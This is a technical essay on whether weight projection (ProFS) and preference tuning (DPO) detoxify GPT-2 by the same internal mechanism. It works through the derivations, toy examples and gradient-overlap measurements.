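# Do weight projection and preference tuning (DPO) detoxify language models by the same mechanism?

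## The two methods and what "the same mechanism" could mean

Language models trained on web text sometimes produce the kinds of insults, slurs and threats it contains. Detoxification means changing a trained model so that it does this less often. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does so through further training on preference pairs, in which a non-toxic text is labelled as preferred and a toxic text as rejected. The training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the preferred texts relative to the rejected ones. Weight projection needs no training. Researchers look for a few directions in the model's internal vector space that are associated with toxic language, then edit the weights so that they can no longer write along those directions. The best-known projection method is ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), which its developers, Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025),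 describe as a denoised version of a single DPO step in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*.

If that is right, projection is a quicker way to make roughly the same change as DPO. One reason to doubt it is that Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined the internals of two models after DPO and concluded that the capabilities from pre-training were "not removed, but rather bypassed".

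The difference matters because a dormant capability can come back, for instance after someone edits a few weights. A toxicity test on the unedited model would not detect this risk, because a model with a dormant capability can give output as clean as that of a model that has lost it.

### Keys, values and the residual stream

GPT-2, the small open model used in most of this research, is a transformer. For each token (a word or a piece of a word), it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds to that vector twice. The attention heads first add information from earlier tokens, and then the feed-forward part, called the MLP layer, adds its own output. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the residual stream with an embedding vector for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

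An MLP layer consists of neurons, and each neuron $i$ has two vectors of weights. The key vector $k_i$ decides how strongly the neuron fires on a given input. The value vector $v_i$ is what the neuron then writes to the residual stream. For an input $x$, with bias terms left out,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=f(x\cdot k_i),$$

where $f$ is a fixed non-linear function and the number $m_i$ is the neuron's activation. In GPT-2, $f$ is a curve called GELU, under which idle neurons have small negative activations instead of zero.

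This picture comes mainly from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, collected the 25 text openings that activated each key most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key; one key, for example, responded to text about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the token that a value vector favoured most matched the actual next word of its key's strongest example up to 3.5% of the time, which is thousands of times better than chance but far from reliable.

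To read a value vector, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, compared it with the embedding $e_w$ of every token $w$. Adding one neuron's output to the residual stream changes the probability of a token as follows:

$$p(w\mid x+m_i v_i)\;\propto\;\exp(e_w\cdot x)\,\exp(m_i\, e_w\cdot v_i).$$

The score $e_w\cdot v_i$ depends only on the weights, so unlike $m_i$ it doesn't change with the input. The highest-scoring tokens in the vocabulary suggest what the neuron promotes. In GPT-2 medium, Lee and colleagues found that neuron 770 of layer 19 promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash", and that neuron 771 of layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

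Most vectors are not so easy to interpret. Graduate students who reviewed the top tokens of 120 value vectors from the smallest GPT-2 could match 37% of the tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* is more favorable, as its title indicates. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that researchers train to split a model's activations into readable features. Either way, a vector's top tokens only suggest what it does, and only an intervention can confirm it.

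A neuron writes $m_i v_i$, so its toxic contribution can shrink in two ways: $v_i$ can change, so that the neuron writes something else when it fires, or $m_i$ can fall, so that it fires less. Geva and colleagues cut GPT-2's toxicity by almost half by changing activations alone, raising those of just ten value vectors.

### What the DPO loss asks for

DPO began as a simplification. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model on people's preferences and then train the language model to earn high reward without straying far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, wrote down the best possible language model for a given reward and turned the formula around, so that the language model's own probabilities express the reward. The separate reward model drops out, and what remains is a loss on preference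 pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log r_{\mathrm{non}}-\log r_{\mathrm{tox}})\big)\big],\qquad r_{\mathrm{non}}=\frac{\pi(y_{\mathrm{non}}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_{\mathrm{non}}\mid x)},\qquad r_{\mathrm{tox}}=\frac{\pi(y_{\mathrm{tox}}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_{\mathrm{tox}}\mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_{\mathrm{non}}$ the preferred (non-toxic) continuation and $y_{\mathrm{tox}}$ the rejected (toxic) one. The model being trained assigns the probabilities $\pi$, and a frozen copy of the original model assigns $\pi_0$. The fraction $r_{\mathrm{non}}$ measures how much more probable the non-toxic text has become since training began, and $r_{\mathrm{tox}}$ does the same for the toxic text. The logistic function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows, so the loss falls as $\log r_{\mathrm{non}}$ increases relative to $\log r_{\mathrm{tox}}$. $\mathbb{E}$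 is the average over all pairs. The constant $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to the original. A smaller $\beta$ lets the probabilities move further before the loss levels off.

Before the first training step, the two models are identical, both fractions equal 1, and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of a non-toxic text and divides that of its toxic partner by ten, the expression inside $\sigma$ is 0.30 with $\beta=0.1$, the value that Lee and colleagues use, and the loss is still 0.55. Rafailov and colleagues also derived the gradient, in which each pair has a weight that grows with how wrongly the current model ranks the two texts. That weight has dropped only from 0.50 to 0.43, so the pair still contributes almost as much to the gradient as it did at the start.

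This loss is calculated only from probabilities of text. It has no term for a layer, a neuron or a direction, so any set of weights that gives the right output probabilities would satisfy it equally well. Finding out which set training arrives at requires measurement.

### What ProFS does to the weights

ProFS changes the model's internals first, and the model's output changes as a result. Uppaal and colleagues also start from pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts, then edit each chosen layer as follows.

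1. Run $N$ pairs through the model and record one embedding (a vector that summarises the text) for each text at that layer. Stack the toxic embeddings as the rows of a matrix $X_{\mathrm{tox}}$ and the non-toxic ones as $X_{\mathrm{non}}$, and subtract: $T^0=X_{\mathrm{tox}}-X_{\mathrm{non}}$. Whatever the two texts of a pair share, such as their topic, should largely cancel.
2. Average the non-toxic embeddings to get the corpus mean $\mu$, and remove the component along $\mu$ from every row: $T=T^0\left(I-\mu\mu^\top/\lVert\mu\rVert^2\right)$.
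3. Apply singular value decomposition to $T$. This yields perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the difference between toxic and non-toxic texts each one accounts for. Keep the top $k$ of them, $s_1,\dots,s_k$, as the toxic subspace, and form $P=\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_j s_j^\top$, the matrix that projects any vector onto it.
4. Replace the layer's matrix of value vectors $W$ by $(I-P)W$.

The method fails unless the corpus mean, $\mu$, is removed. At layer 14 of GPT-2 medium, the tokens nearest to $\mu$ are commas, "and" and "the", so $\mu$ encodes common features of ordinary English. When Uppaal and colleagues skipped this step, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts normal text, was 94.9 instead of 32.5, and its output became nonsense.

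The tokens nearest to each singular vector also support a small $k$. At layer 14, the tokens nearest to the top vector are slurs and swear words, and those nearest to the second are "damn", "stupid" and similar words. The next two vectors relate to topics rather than toxicity, with tokens such as "disclaimer" and "Opinion" for one and "nation" and "globalization" for the other. For GPT-2, the team estimated statistically how many directions stand out from the noise, then chose $k=2$ by cross-validation. For larger models they used $k=10$. They edit only the later layers, where earlier research had located meaning as opposed to surface patterns. The exact range is less clear, since the main text gives layer 11 as the starting point for GPT-2 but the appendix gives layers 15 to 24.

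The edit removes every value vector's components along only 2 of 1,024 dimensions in an edited layer and keeps the rest. The weighted sum $\sum_i m_i(I-P)v_i$ then has no component in the toxic subspace, whatever the activations. But this holds only for one layer at a time, each with its own $P$, so the attention heads and the unedited early layers can still add toxic components to the residual stream. So can the constant output bias in MLP layers, which appears in the full formula in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), because multiplying $W$ does not change it.

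A made-up neuron shows how projection differs from a bypass, in which toxic neurons keep their value vectors but fire less. If the neuron's value vector has a component of 3 along a toxic direction and 1 along a harmless one, and its activation on some prompt is 0.5, it writes 1.5 units of toxic content and 0.5 of harmless content. Projection sets the toxic component to zero and leaves the harmless 0.5. A bypass leaves the vector alone and lowers the activation to, say, 0.05, so the neuron writes 0.15 toxic units and 0.05 harmless ones. Both models look clean on this prompt. But if the activation in each model rises tenfold, the bypassed neuron writes 1.5 toxic units, as it did before detoxification, while the projected neuron still writes none.

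### The shared test bed

We can compare the two methods because Uppaal and colleagues reused most of Lee and colleagues' set-up. The main model in both papers is GPT-2 medium, which is tiny by current standards, with 355 million parameters. It has 24 layers, a residual stream 1,024 numbers wide and 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer, which makes 98,304 value vectors in all. Both papers also study models with six or seven billion parameters, including Llama 2 and Mistral, in which a gate multiplies each neuron's activation but the value vectors play the same role.

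The preference pairs are synthetic. Lee and colleagues first trained a toxicity probe, a linear classifier that takes GPT-2's last-layer residual stream as input, on 561,808 labelled online comments. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out comments, and its weight vector serves as a single toxic direction. They then prompted GPT-2 with sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and used its most probable continuation as the preferred text. They generated the rejected text with PPLM, a technique that shifts a model's activations during generation along the gradients of a classifier, with the probe as the classifier. This gave 24,576 pairs, and DPO training used about 6,700 of them before the validation loss stopped improving.

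Some of the rejected texts in these pairs are not toxic. Uppaal and colleagues reproduce one that is a harmless passage about a netball competition. Also, Lee and colleagues steered the toxic texts with a probe that is a single direction in GPT-2's internal space. The two texts in a pair may therefore differ along few directions partly because of how they were generated, which would help a method that searches for few directions. Insults written by people could differ from non-toxic text along more directions.

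Lee and colleagues and Uppaal and colleagues both test on RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built from about 100,000 sentences from web pages, taken in equal numbers from four bands of toxicity. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt for a model to complete. Of these prompts, 1,225 drew at least one highly toxic completion from each of the five untreated models they tried. Many of these 1,225 are toxic themselves, while others only lead that way, with an opening such as "full of". Both teams use the dataset's "challenge" subset of 1,199 such prompts.

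An automatic classifier then gives each completion a toxicity score. Lee and colleagues use Perspective API, a commercial service, and report 0.453 for untreated GPT-2 medium. Uppaal and colleagues use an open classifier called Detoxify and report 48% for the same model. Their perplexities for it also differ, at 21.7 and 29.7. Scores can therefore be compared within each paper but not between the two. Gehman and colleagues also warn that such classifiers rely heavily on swear words and overrate the toxicity of text that merely mentions a minority. Because of the reliance on swear words, these classifiers will overstate how well a method detoxifies if its main effect is to suppress swearing.

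### Four senses of "the same mechanism"

The claim that weight projection and DPO share a mechanism can mean at least four things, and evidence for one does not count as evidence for the others.

"The same mechanism" can mean that DPO's first update has the same direction as the ProFS edit. Uppaal and colleagues call ProFS a denoised DPO step in this sense, because DPO's first gradient should push the MLP value matrices along the subspace that ProFS removes. The claim is precise enough to check by computing the gradient, but it covers only the first step. Lee and colleagues train for about 1,700 steps (about 6,700 pairs, four per step), and the direction of the first step does not determine the direction of the rest. The changes also differ in size, since a gradient step shifts the weights slightly and a projection removes a whole component at once.

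A stronger claim is that both methods change the same weights in the same way. Projection changes only the value matrices of the later layers. The difference between the old and new matrix is $PW$, which lies entirely in the toxic subspace and has rank at most 2 for GPT-2. Researchers can check whether DPO makes the same kind of change by subtracting the original weights from those of a DPO-tuned model. If the two detoxified models had identical weights, that would settle the remaining questions, because a model's activations and its reaction to tampering both follow from its weights. Lee and colleagues found that DPO leaves the toxic value vectors almost unchanged, which already makes such a match unlikely.

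Different weights could still produce the same change in activations. To test this, one can run the same text through the original and both detoxified models, then compare how strongly each neuron fires and what the residual stream contains at each layer. ProFS cannot change any neuron's activation in the first layer it edits, because that layer's input and key vectors stay the same. It can change activations only in later layers, a restriction that DPO does not have. The comparison must also include neurons that are not plainly toxic, because the plainly toxic ones account for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect in the four models that Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) examined in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*.

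Finally, the two methods might respond alike to attempts at reversal. This sense matters most to someone who releases a model's weights to the public. Raising the activation of the made-up neuron above restores the toxic output after a bypass but does nothing after a projection, so the answer in this sense could differ from the answers in the others. Nobody can recompute the deleted components from the edited weights alone, since $I-P$ has no inverse. But further training on toxic text could add new components to the same matrices, or route around them through layers that ProFS never edited. A fair test has to use the same attack on both models, with the same amount of data and computation.

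## The algebra that links projection to one DPO step

Uppaal and colleagues justify the phrase "denoised DPO step" with a two-part derivation. The first part uses a statistical model of a layer's embeddings, in which singular value decomposition (SVD) recovers the toxic subspace. The second uses a language model simple enough that DPO's first gradient can be written in one line. The same toxic directions appear in both parts, so they conclude that ProFS does what a DPO step does, but without the noise. They call this link "conceptual" in the paper. In a November 2025 post they make a stronger claim, describing ProFS as a "closed-form" variant of a DPO step and DPO as slowly converging on the subspace that ProFS computes directly.

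The derivation shows that DPO's first gradient contains a toxic part, but not that the ProFS edit removes that part. The reasons below come from working through the paper's own equations, not from a published review or reply.

### The factor model

Take one layer and the $i$-th pair of texts, with embeddings $h_i^{\mathrm{tox}}$ and $h_i^{\mathrm{non}}$. Uppaal and colleagues assume that each embedding is a sum of a few parts:

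$$h_i^{\mathrm{tox}}=a_i^{\mathrm{tox}}\mu+Bz_i+Cc_i+u_i^{\mathrm{tox}},\qquad h_i^{\mathrm{non}}=a_i^{\mathrm{non}}\mu+Cc_i+u_i^{\mathrm{non}}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the corpus mean, a direction associated with commas and function words, and the numbers $a_i$ measure how much of it each text contains. The columns of $B$ are $k$ toxic directions, and $z_i$ gives the toxic text's coordinates along them. The columns of $C$ are context directions such as topic, and $c_i$ gives the pair's coordinates along them. The vectors $u_i$ are noise. The assumptions are that both texts share exactly the same context and that the non-toxic text has no toxic component.

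Subtracting one embedding from the other cancels the context, and removing the component along $\mu$ cancels the mean. Stacked over all $N$ pairs, the result is the matrix $T$ that ProFS decomposes:

$$T=ZB_*^\top+E,\qquad B_*=\left(I-\frac{\mu\mu^\top}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}\right)B.$$

Row $i$ of $Z$ is $z_i$, and $E$ is the leftover noise. If $E$ were zero, the top $k$ singular vectors of $T$ would span the same space as the columns of $B_*$.

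The assumption of a common mean has good support. In GPT-2 medium, with 500 pairs, Uppaal and colleagues found that the average toxic and non-toxic embeddings point in almost the same direction at every layer. The assumption of a common context has weaker support. In one training pair, both texts open with the same words about a television advertisement, but the preferred text continues with Donald Trump Jr. and the toxic one with a rapper. The pair differs in topic as well as toxicity, so its context doesn't cancel. That would explain why the third and fourth singular vectors at layer 14 relate to topics, even though $T$ should contain no topics under the model as written.

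### The error bound

Because of the noise, the projection $P$ that ProFS computes differs somewhat from $P_*$, the projection onto the true (centred) toxic subspace. Two classical results, the Davis-Kahan and Wedin theorems, limit how far noise can rotate the singular subspace of a matrix. They give

$$\lVert P-P_*\rVert\;\le\;\kappa_k\,\frac{\lVert E\rVert}{\sigma_k(ZB_*^\top)}.$$

The left side is the sine of the largest angle between the two subspaces. It is 0 if they coincide and 1 if ProFS misses some toxic direction entirely. On the right, $\lVert E\rVert$ is the strength of the noise along its strongest direction, $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the weakest of the $k$ toxic directions, and $\kappa_k$ is a constant.

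For a single toxic direction and independent standard normal noise, Uppaal and colleagues simplify the right side to a constant times $(\sqrt N+\sqrt D)/(\lVert Z\rVert\,\lVert B_*\rVert)$, where $D$ is the width of the residual stream. If entries of the toxic signal are about as large as entries of the noise, this becomes a constant times $(1/\sqrt N+1/\sqrt D)$. With $D=1{,}024$ and the constant set to 1, the bound is 0.17 for 50 pairs and 0.08 for 500, which correspond to angles of about 10 and 4 degrees. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the constant or the strength of the signal. Still, they make it plausible that a few dozen pairs are enough to locate a strong toxic direction.

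The bound also assumes that $k$ is known. Uppaal and colleagues estimated it for each layer of GPT-2 from 50 pairs and mostly got 2 or 3, occasionally 4 or 5. ProFS with $k=2$ may therefore fail to remove a toxic direction in some layers.

The bound concerns how well SVD recovers the directions along which two sets of texts differ. It does not involve DPO, and it would hold just as well if the texts differed in topic rather than toxicity.

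### DPO's first gradient in a one-matrix model

To bring in DPO, Uppaal and colleagues replace the transformer with a model that has one trainable weight matrix $W$ and a fixed output vector $e_y$ for each token $y$:

$$\pi_W(y\mid h)=\frac{\exp(e_y^\top Wh)}{S(h)},\qquad S(h)=\sum_{v}\exp(e_v^\top Wh).$$

The sum $S(h)$ runs over the vocabulary and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The model has no attention and no non-linearity, and each layer feeds the output directly, as if no other layers came after it. Uppaal and colleagues say they chose the linear form for simplicity.

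At the first step, every pair has the same weight in the gradient. If each text contributes one predicted token, their result amounts to

$$G=\frac{\beta}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(e_i^{\mathrm{tox}}(h_i^{\mathrm{tox}})^\top-e_i^{\mathrm{non}}(h_i^{\mathrm{non}})^\top\right),$$

and training subtracts a small multiple of $G$ from $W$. The published formula has the opposite sign, because the appendix puts the toxic text where DPO's loss has the preferred one, and it lacks the factor of one half. Both slips are harmless here, since a projection depends on neither the sign nor the length of the vectors that define it.

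Each term in $G$ is an outer product, a matrix of the form $eh^\top$. Multiplied by an input $h'$, it yields $(h\cdot h')\,e$. Subtracting it from $W$ therefore lowers the output along $e$, and does so most strongly for inputs that resemble $h$. Substituting the factor model splits the contribution of one pair into four parts (with the index $i$ left out):

$$\underbrace{(a^{\mathrm{tox}}e^{\mathrm{tox}}-a^{\mathrm{non}}e^{\mathrm{non}})\mu^\top}_{\text{mean}}+\underbrace{e^{\mathrm{tox}}z^\top B^\top}_{\text{toxic}}+\underbrace{(e^{\mathrm{tox}}-e^{\mathrm{non}})c^\top C^\top}_{\text{context}}+\underbrace{e^{\mathrm{tox}}(u^{\mathrm{tox}})^\top-e^{\mathrm{non}}(u^{\mathrm{non}})^\top}_{\text{noise}}.$$

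The toxic part contains $B$, the matrix whose column space ProFS estimates. Uppaal and colleagues therefore interpret DPO's first step as noisily removing $B$ from $W$, and ProFS as doing the same with a better estimate of $B$.

### Why an average is noisier than SVD

DPO's gradient is an average over pairs, so the noise in it shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$. With 500 pairs, the noise is about 22 times smaller than with one. The remaining noise is spread over all the dimensions of the input, and the training step applies all of it. SVD keeps only the top $k$ directions, which removes nearly all the noise.

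An average can also lose part of the signal. Suppose the toxic subspace has two directions and two pairs have toxic components $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Their average is $(1,0)$, which loses the second direction. SVD finds both directions because it depends on $T^\top T$, in which each pair's sign cancels out. For the same reason, swapped labels don't affect it. In the DPO gradient, each component is multiplied by its own token vector, so the second direction cancels only partially if the two pairs involve different toxic tokens.

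SVD has less advantage over plain averaging when the pairs are alike. If every pair had the same toxic component, averaging the embedding differences would estimate its direction about as accurately as SVD, since both errors shrink as $1/\sqrt N$.

"Denoised" is also misleading for the mean part, because there ProFS removes a systematic component of the gradient as well as noise. By definition, $\mu$ is the average non-toxic embedding, so the numbers $a^{\mathrm{non}}$ are around 1, and with a shared mean the numbers $a^{\mathrm{tox}}$ should be similar. The mean part then averages to roughly $(\bar e^{\mathrm{tox}}-\bar e^{\mathrm{non}})\mu^\top$, where the bars denote averages over pairs. So even with unlimited data, DPO's first step would change the model's response to $\mu$, which ProFS preserves because deleting it ruins the model's English. The context part averages out only if the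 topic of a text is unrelated to the tokens that follow.

### When the normalizing terms cancel

The sum $S(h)$ depends on $W$ too, and so it contributes to the gradient. Uppaal and colleagues state that these contributions cancel when one subtracts the two texts of a pair. The full derivative is

$$\nabla_W\log\pi_W(y\mid h)=\big(e_y-\bar e(h)\big)h^\top,\qquad \bar e(h)=\sum_v\pi_W(v\mid h)\,e_v,$$

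where $\bar e(h)$ is the average of all token vectors, weighted by the model's own predictions. Whether it cancels depends on where in the text the model is.

In one training pair, both texts begin "NY 92 begins as a". The preferred one continues with "short film" and the toxic one with "dumpster fire". If each word is one token, the model predicts "short" and "dumpster" from the same prefix, and so from the same hidden state $h$. The two copies of $\bar e(h)h^\top$ are therefore equal and correctly cancel, which leaves $(e^{\mathrm{tox}}-e^{\mathrm{non}})h^\top$. But because $h^{\mathrm{tox}}$ and $h^{\mathrm{non}}$ are the same vector, the pair has no toxic factor $z_i$, and the term containing $B$ drops out of the expansion. Uppaal and colleagues define the hidden state as the encoding of the prompt plus the tokens already generated, and they work through this case by setting the number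 of generated tokens to one, but they then apply a factor model in which the two states differ.

One word later, the prefixes differ because one ends in "short" and the other in "dumpster". ProFS now has a difference of hidden states to decompose, but the normalizing terms no longer cancel. They leave the remainder $\bar e(h^{\mathrm{non}})(h^{\mathrm{non}})^\top-\bar e(h^{\mathrm{tox}})(h^{\mathrm{tox}})^\top$. Uppaal and colleagues write that longer continuations need only "notational book-keeping", but this overlooks the remainder.

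Other analyses of DPO also treat the one-token case as special. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, for one-token responses with a shared, frozen hidden state and a trainable last layer, DPO raises the log-probability of the preferred token and lowers that of the rejected one. For longer responses, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, derived how the probability of the preferred text changes during training. Their formula has a term that the one-token version lacks, built from inner products between hidden states at different points in the preferred and rejected texts.

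We can repair this gap in the derivation by replacing every token vector $e_y$ in the four-part expansion with $e_y-\bar e(h)$, the difference between the actual token and the model's average prediction. The expansion then holds for states that differ. The toxic part becomes $(e^{\mathrm{tox}}-\bar e(h^{\mathrm{tox}}))z^\top B^\top$, which still contains $B$ but is close to zero wherever the model already predicts the toxic token with near certainty.

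A set-up from Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, shows what it takes to have both the cancellation and a difference of hidden states. They used DPO to train the last layer of Llama 2 to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it would say a given statement. Both answers to a statement share one hidden state, so the normalizing terms cancel. But "Yes" is the preferred answer for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, and the first update is proportional to

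$$\frac{\beta}{4}\,(\hat y_{\mathrm{yes}}-\hat y_{\mathrm{no}})\,b^\top,$$

where the vectors $\hat y$ pick out the two answers and $b$ is the mean hidden state of the "Yes" statements minus that of the "No" statements. The difference arises because the preferred answer flips between prompts. Detoxification pairs have no such flip. The toxic text is always the rejected one, so at the first differing token the hidden states add up to an average and no subtraction takes place.

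### Input side and output side

A more serious problem is the position of $B$. In the toxic part of the gradient, $e^{\mathrm{tox}}z^\top B^\top$, it is on the right, so it acts on the incoming hidden state. Subtracting this part makes $W$ respond less to toxic features in its input, and $W(I-P)$ would remove that response completely. ProFS instead computes $(I-P)W$, which leaves the response to toxic input in place but removes toxic features from the output of $W$. The appendix moves from the first form to the second without explaining the change.

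This is easy to miss in the toy model because $W$ is square and $P$ fits on either side. In GPT-2 medium, a value matrix takes in 4,096 neuron activations and writes 1,024 numbers to the residual stream, so the 1,024 by 1,024 matrix $P$ can only multiply the output side. The factor model doesn't describe the neuron activations, which are the value matrix's true input.

*Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) uses an input-side method. It applies SVD to a gradient matrix, whereas ProFS applies it to embedding differences, and then projects hidden states using the top right singular vectors, which are on the input side. If the gradient is a low-rank signal plus unstructured noise, these vectors are stable and most of the noise falls into the discarded ones. Hidden states perpendicular to the chosen subspace keep exactly the same token scores. This method is closer than ProFS to literally denoising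 a gradient, and it produces a different edit.

The output side of the gradient can still link ProFS to DPO. At the first token where two texts differ, the contribution to the gradient is $(e^{\mathrm{tox}}-e^{\mathrm{non}})h^\top$. Every column is a multiple of $e^{\mathrm{tox}}-e^{\mathrm{non}}$, so DPO's step changes $W$'s output along differences between toxic and non-toxic token vectors. The ProFS subspace seems to resemble those differences, since the tokens nearest to its top two vectors at layer 14 are slurs, swear words and mild insults. On this reading, both methods reduce $W$'s output in the direction of toxic tokens. This argument doesn't require a difference of hidden states or a factor model of the gradient's input side.

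Results from Razin and colleagues support the DPO half of it. They proved that when a model trains on one pair of single-token responses, the log-probability of any other token changes according to how well its output vector aligns with the difference between the preferred and rejected vectors. A step against one slur should therefore also lower the probability of similar slurs. The same effect can make the preferred token less likely when it is close in meaning to the rejected one. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability.

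The ProFS half is less certain. A list of nearest tokens ranks the vocabulary but doesn't measure how much of $e^{\mathrm{tox}}-e^{\mathrm{non}}$ lies inside the toxic subspace. In 1,024 dimensions, a vector's nearest tokens can be slurs even if only a small part of its length lies in their direction. The argument also assumes that the token vectors reach a middle layer unchanged, but the gradient must first pass back through every later layer. Both points need measurement, and Uppaal and colleagues measured the overlap between DPO's actual first gradient and the output-side subspace.

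### A 2 by 2 example

Even if the overlap were perfect, a DPO step would still be a different operation from a projection. ProFS changes the weights by $-PW$. A DPO step with learning rate $\eta$ changes them by $-\eta G$, or by $-\eta PG$ if it is denoised by keeping only its toxic outputs. The size and pattern of the ProFS change come from the weights, whereas those of the DPO step come from the training data.

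A small example makes the contrast concrete. Let the first row of $W$ write toxic output and the second row harmless output:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.1&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Projection deletes the toxic row. A step of 0.1 along the gradient shaves a little off both rows:

$$(I-P)W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W-0.1\,G=\begin{pmatrix}1.95&0.95\\-0.01&0.99\end{pmatrix}.$$

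The input-side edit $W(I-P)$ would delete the first column instead. Both rows would become $(0,1)$, and the matrix could still write toxic output.

In this example, the toxic row accounts for 98% of the gradient's length, which is nearly ideal for the shared-mechanism claim. The two edited matrices still behave differently, as their outputs for two inputs show.

| Input | Output | Original | After projection | After one DPO step |
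|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | toxic | 3 | 0 | 2.90 |
| | harmless | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| $(-2,3)$ | toxic | −1 | 0 | −1.05 |
| | harmless | 3 | 3 | 2.99 |

The two methods' effects differ mainly in size for the input $(1,1)$, but have opposite signs for $(-2,3)$. For the second input, the original matrix's output has a component of $-1$ along the toxic direction, which makes toxic tokens less likely. Projection raises this component to 0, while the DPO step lowers it further.

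Such a conflict could arise in real models. In the simplified model, a DPO step lowers the toxic output for every input that has a positive inner product with the average hidden state, whereas a projection lowers it only where it was already positive. Positive inner products are typical. For Llama 3 8B on a standard preference dataset, Razin and colleagues found them between the hidden states of different responses in more than 99% of cases.

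Taking more DPO steps doesn't reproduce projection. If the gradient stayed constant, the toxic row would be $(1,0)$ after 20 steps and $(0,-1)$ after 40. The harmless row would also drift, from $(0,1)$ to $(-0.4,0.6)$ after 40 steps. Denoising would protect the harmless row, but the toxic row would follow the same path and never reach $(0,0)$. To reach it, the gradient's toxic row, $(0.5,0.5)$, would have to be parallel to that of the weights, $(2,1)$. In general, with a single toxic direction $s$, the average hidden state would have to be parallel to $W^\top s$, the input that produces the most toxic output, and the derivation doesn't imply that it is.

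### Beyond the first step

In practice, the gradient changes during training because the weight of each pair changes. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) writes this weight as $\beta(1-a)$, where $a$ is the value of the logistic function in DPO's loss for that pair. At the start, $a$ is one half for every pair, which gives $G$ its factor of one half. Later, the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly get more weight in the average. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version of DPO without this weighting can make a language model degenerate. The plain average that Uppaal and colleagues compare with SVD describes only DPO's first step.

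Some evidence suggests that the first direction can persist. Im and Li proved that, for their "Yes" or "No" task, each update stays close to the difference between the two mean hidden states for a limited number of steps, provided the hidden states are not too widely scattered. When they trained Llama 2's last layer on five different sets of statements, the total change in the weights grew about linearly, as expected if successive updates point the same way.

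But the hidden states in that experiment were fixed, because only the last layer was trainable. Full DPO also changes the layers that produce the hidden states, and this can alter even simple conclusions. For example, the result in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* guarantees that the preferred token gains probability when the hidden states are frozen. Yet when Razin and colleagues trained whole models on single-token pairs, the preferred token lost at least 0.21 of its probability at some point in every run.

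The 2025 post by Uppaal and colleagues raises the possibility that ProFS is a "closed-form limit of DPO", meaning the point that many small DPO updates would eventually reach. This is not true in the one-matrix model. For a pair of single tokens with a shared hidden state, DPO's loss keeps falling as the toxic token's score drops relative to the non-toxic token's, however low it already is. The loss therefore has no minimum where the toxic component is zero, and training that continued in the same direction would make the component negative.

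## Whether DPO's updates point along the toxic subspace

The algebra shows that DPO's first gradient has a toxic part, but not how large that part is in a real network. Uppaal and colleagues measured it. For each layer, they computed $G$, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the matrix of value vectors, at the first training step and with 8, 32 or 128 preference pairs. They then calculated how much of $G$ lies in that layer's toxic subspace:

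$$R=\frac{\lVert PG\rVert_F}{\lVert G\rVert_F}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Since $P$ multiplies $G$ from the left, $PG$ is the part of the gradient that would change the layer's output along toxic directions. The baseline is the average result over ten random matrices used in place of $G$.

The real gradients had a higher $R$ than the random matrices. $R$ was also higher in later layers and rose with the number of pairs. These results are the most direct evidence that the two methods start out similarly. In their 2025 post, Uppaal and colleagues go further and write that, with enough data, both methods move the weights "in almost the same direction". That claim would require $R$ to be close to 1, but even such a high $R$ wouldn't be enough to establish it.

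### How to read the ratio

A random matrix has no preferred direction, so the expected share of its squared norm inside the toxic subspace is $k/D$, where $k$ is the number of toxic directions and $D$ is the width of the residual stream. $R$ is the square root of this share, so for GPT-2 medium, with $k=2$ and $D=1{,}024$, a random matrix would give an $R$ of about 0.044.

| $R$ | Share of squared norm in the toxic subspace | Smallest possible angle to the ProFS edit |
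|---|---|---|
| 0.044 (chance) | 0.2% | 87° |
| 0.3 | 9% | 73° |
| 0.71 | 50% | 45° |
| 0.98 | 96% | 11° |

A ratio far above chance does not mean that the gradient lies mostly in the toxic subspace. A ratio of 0.3, for example, would be nearly seven times chance, but 91% of the gradient's squared norm would lie outside the subspace.

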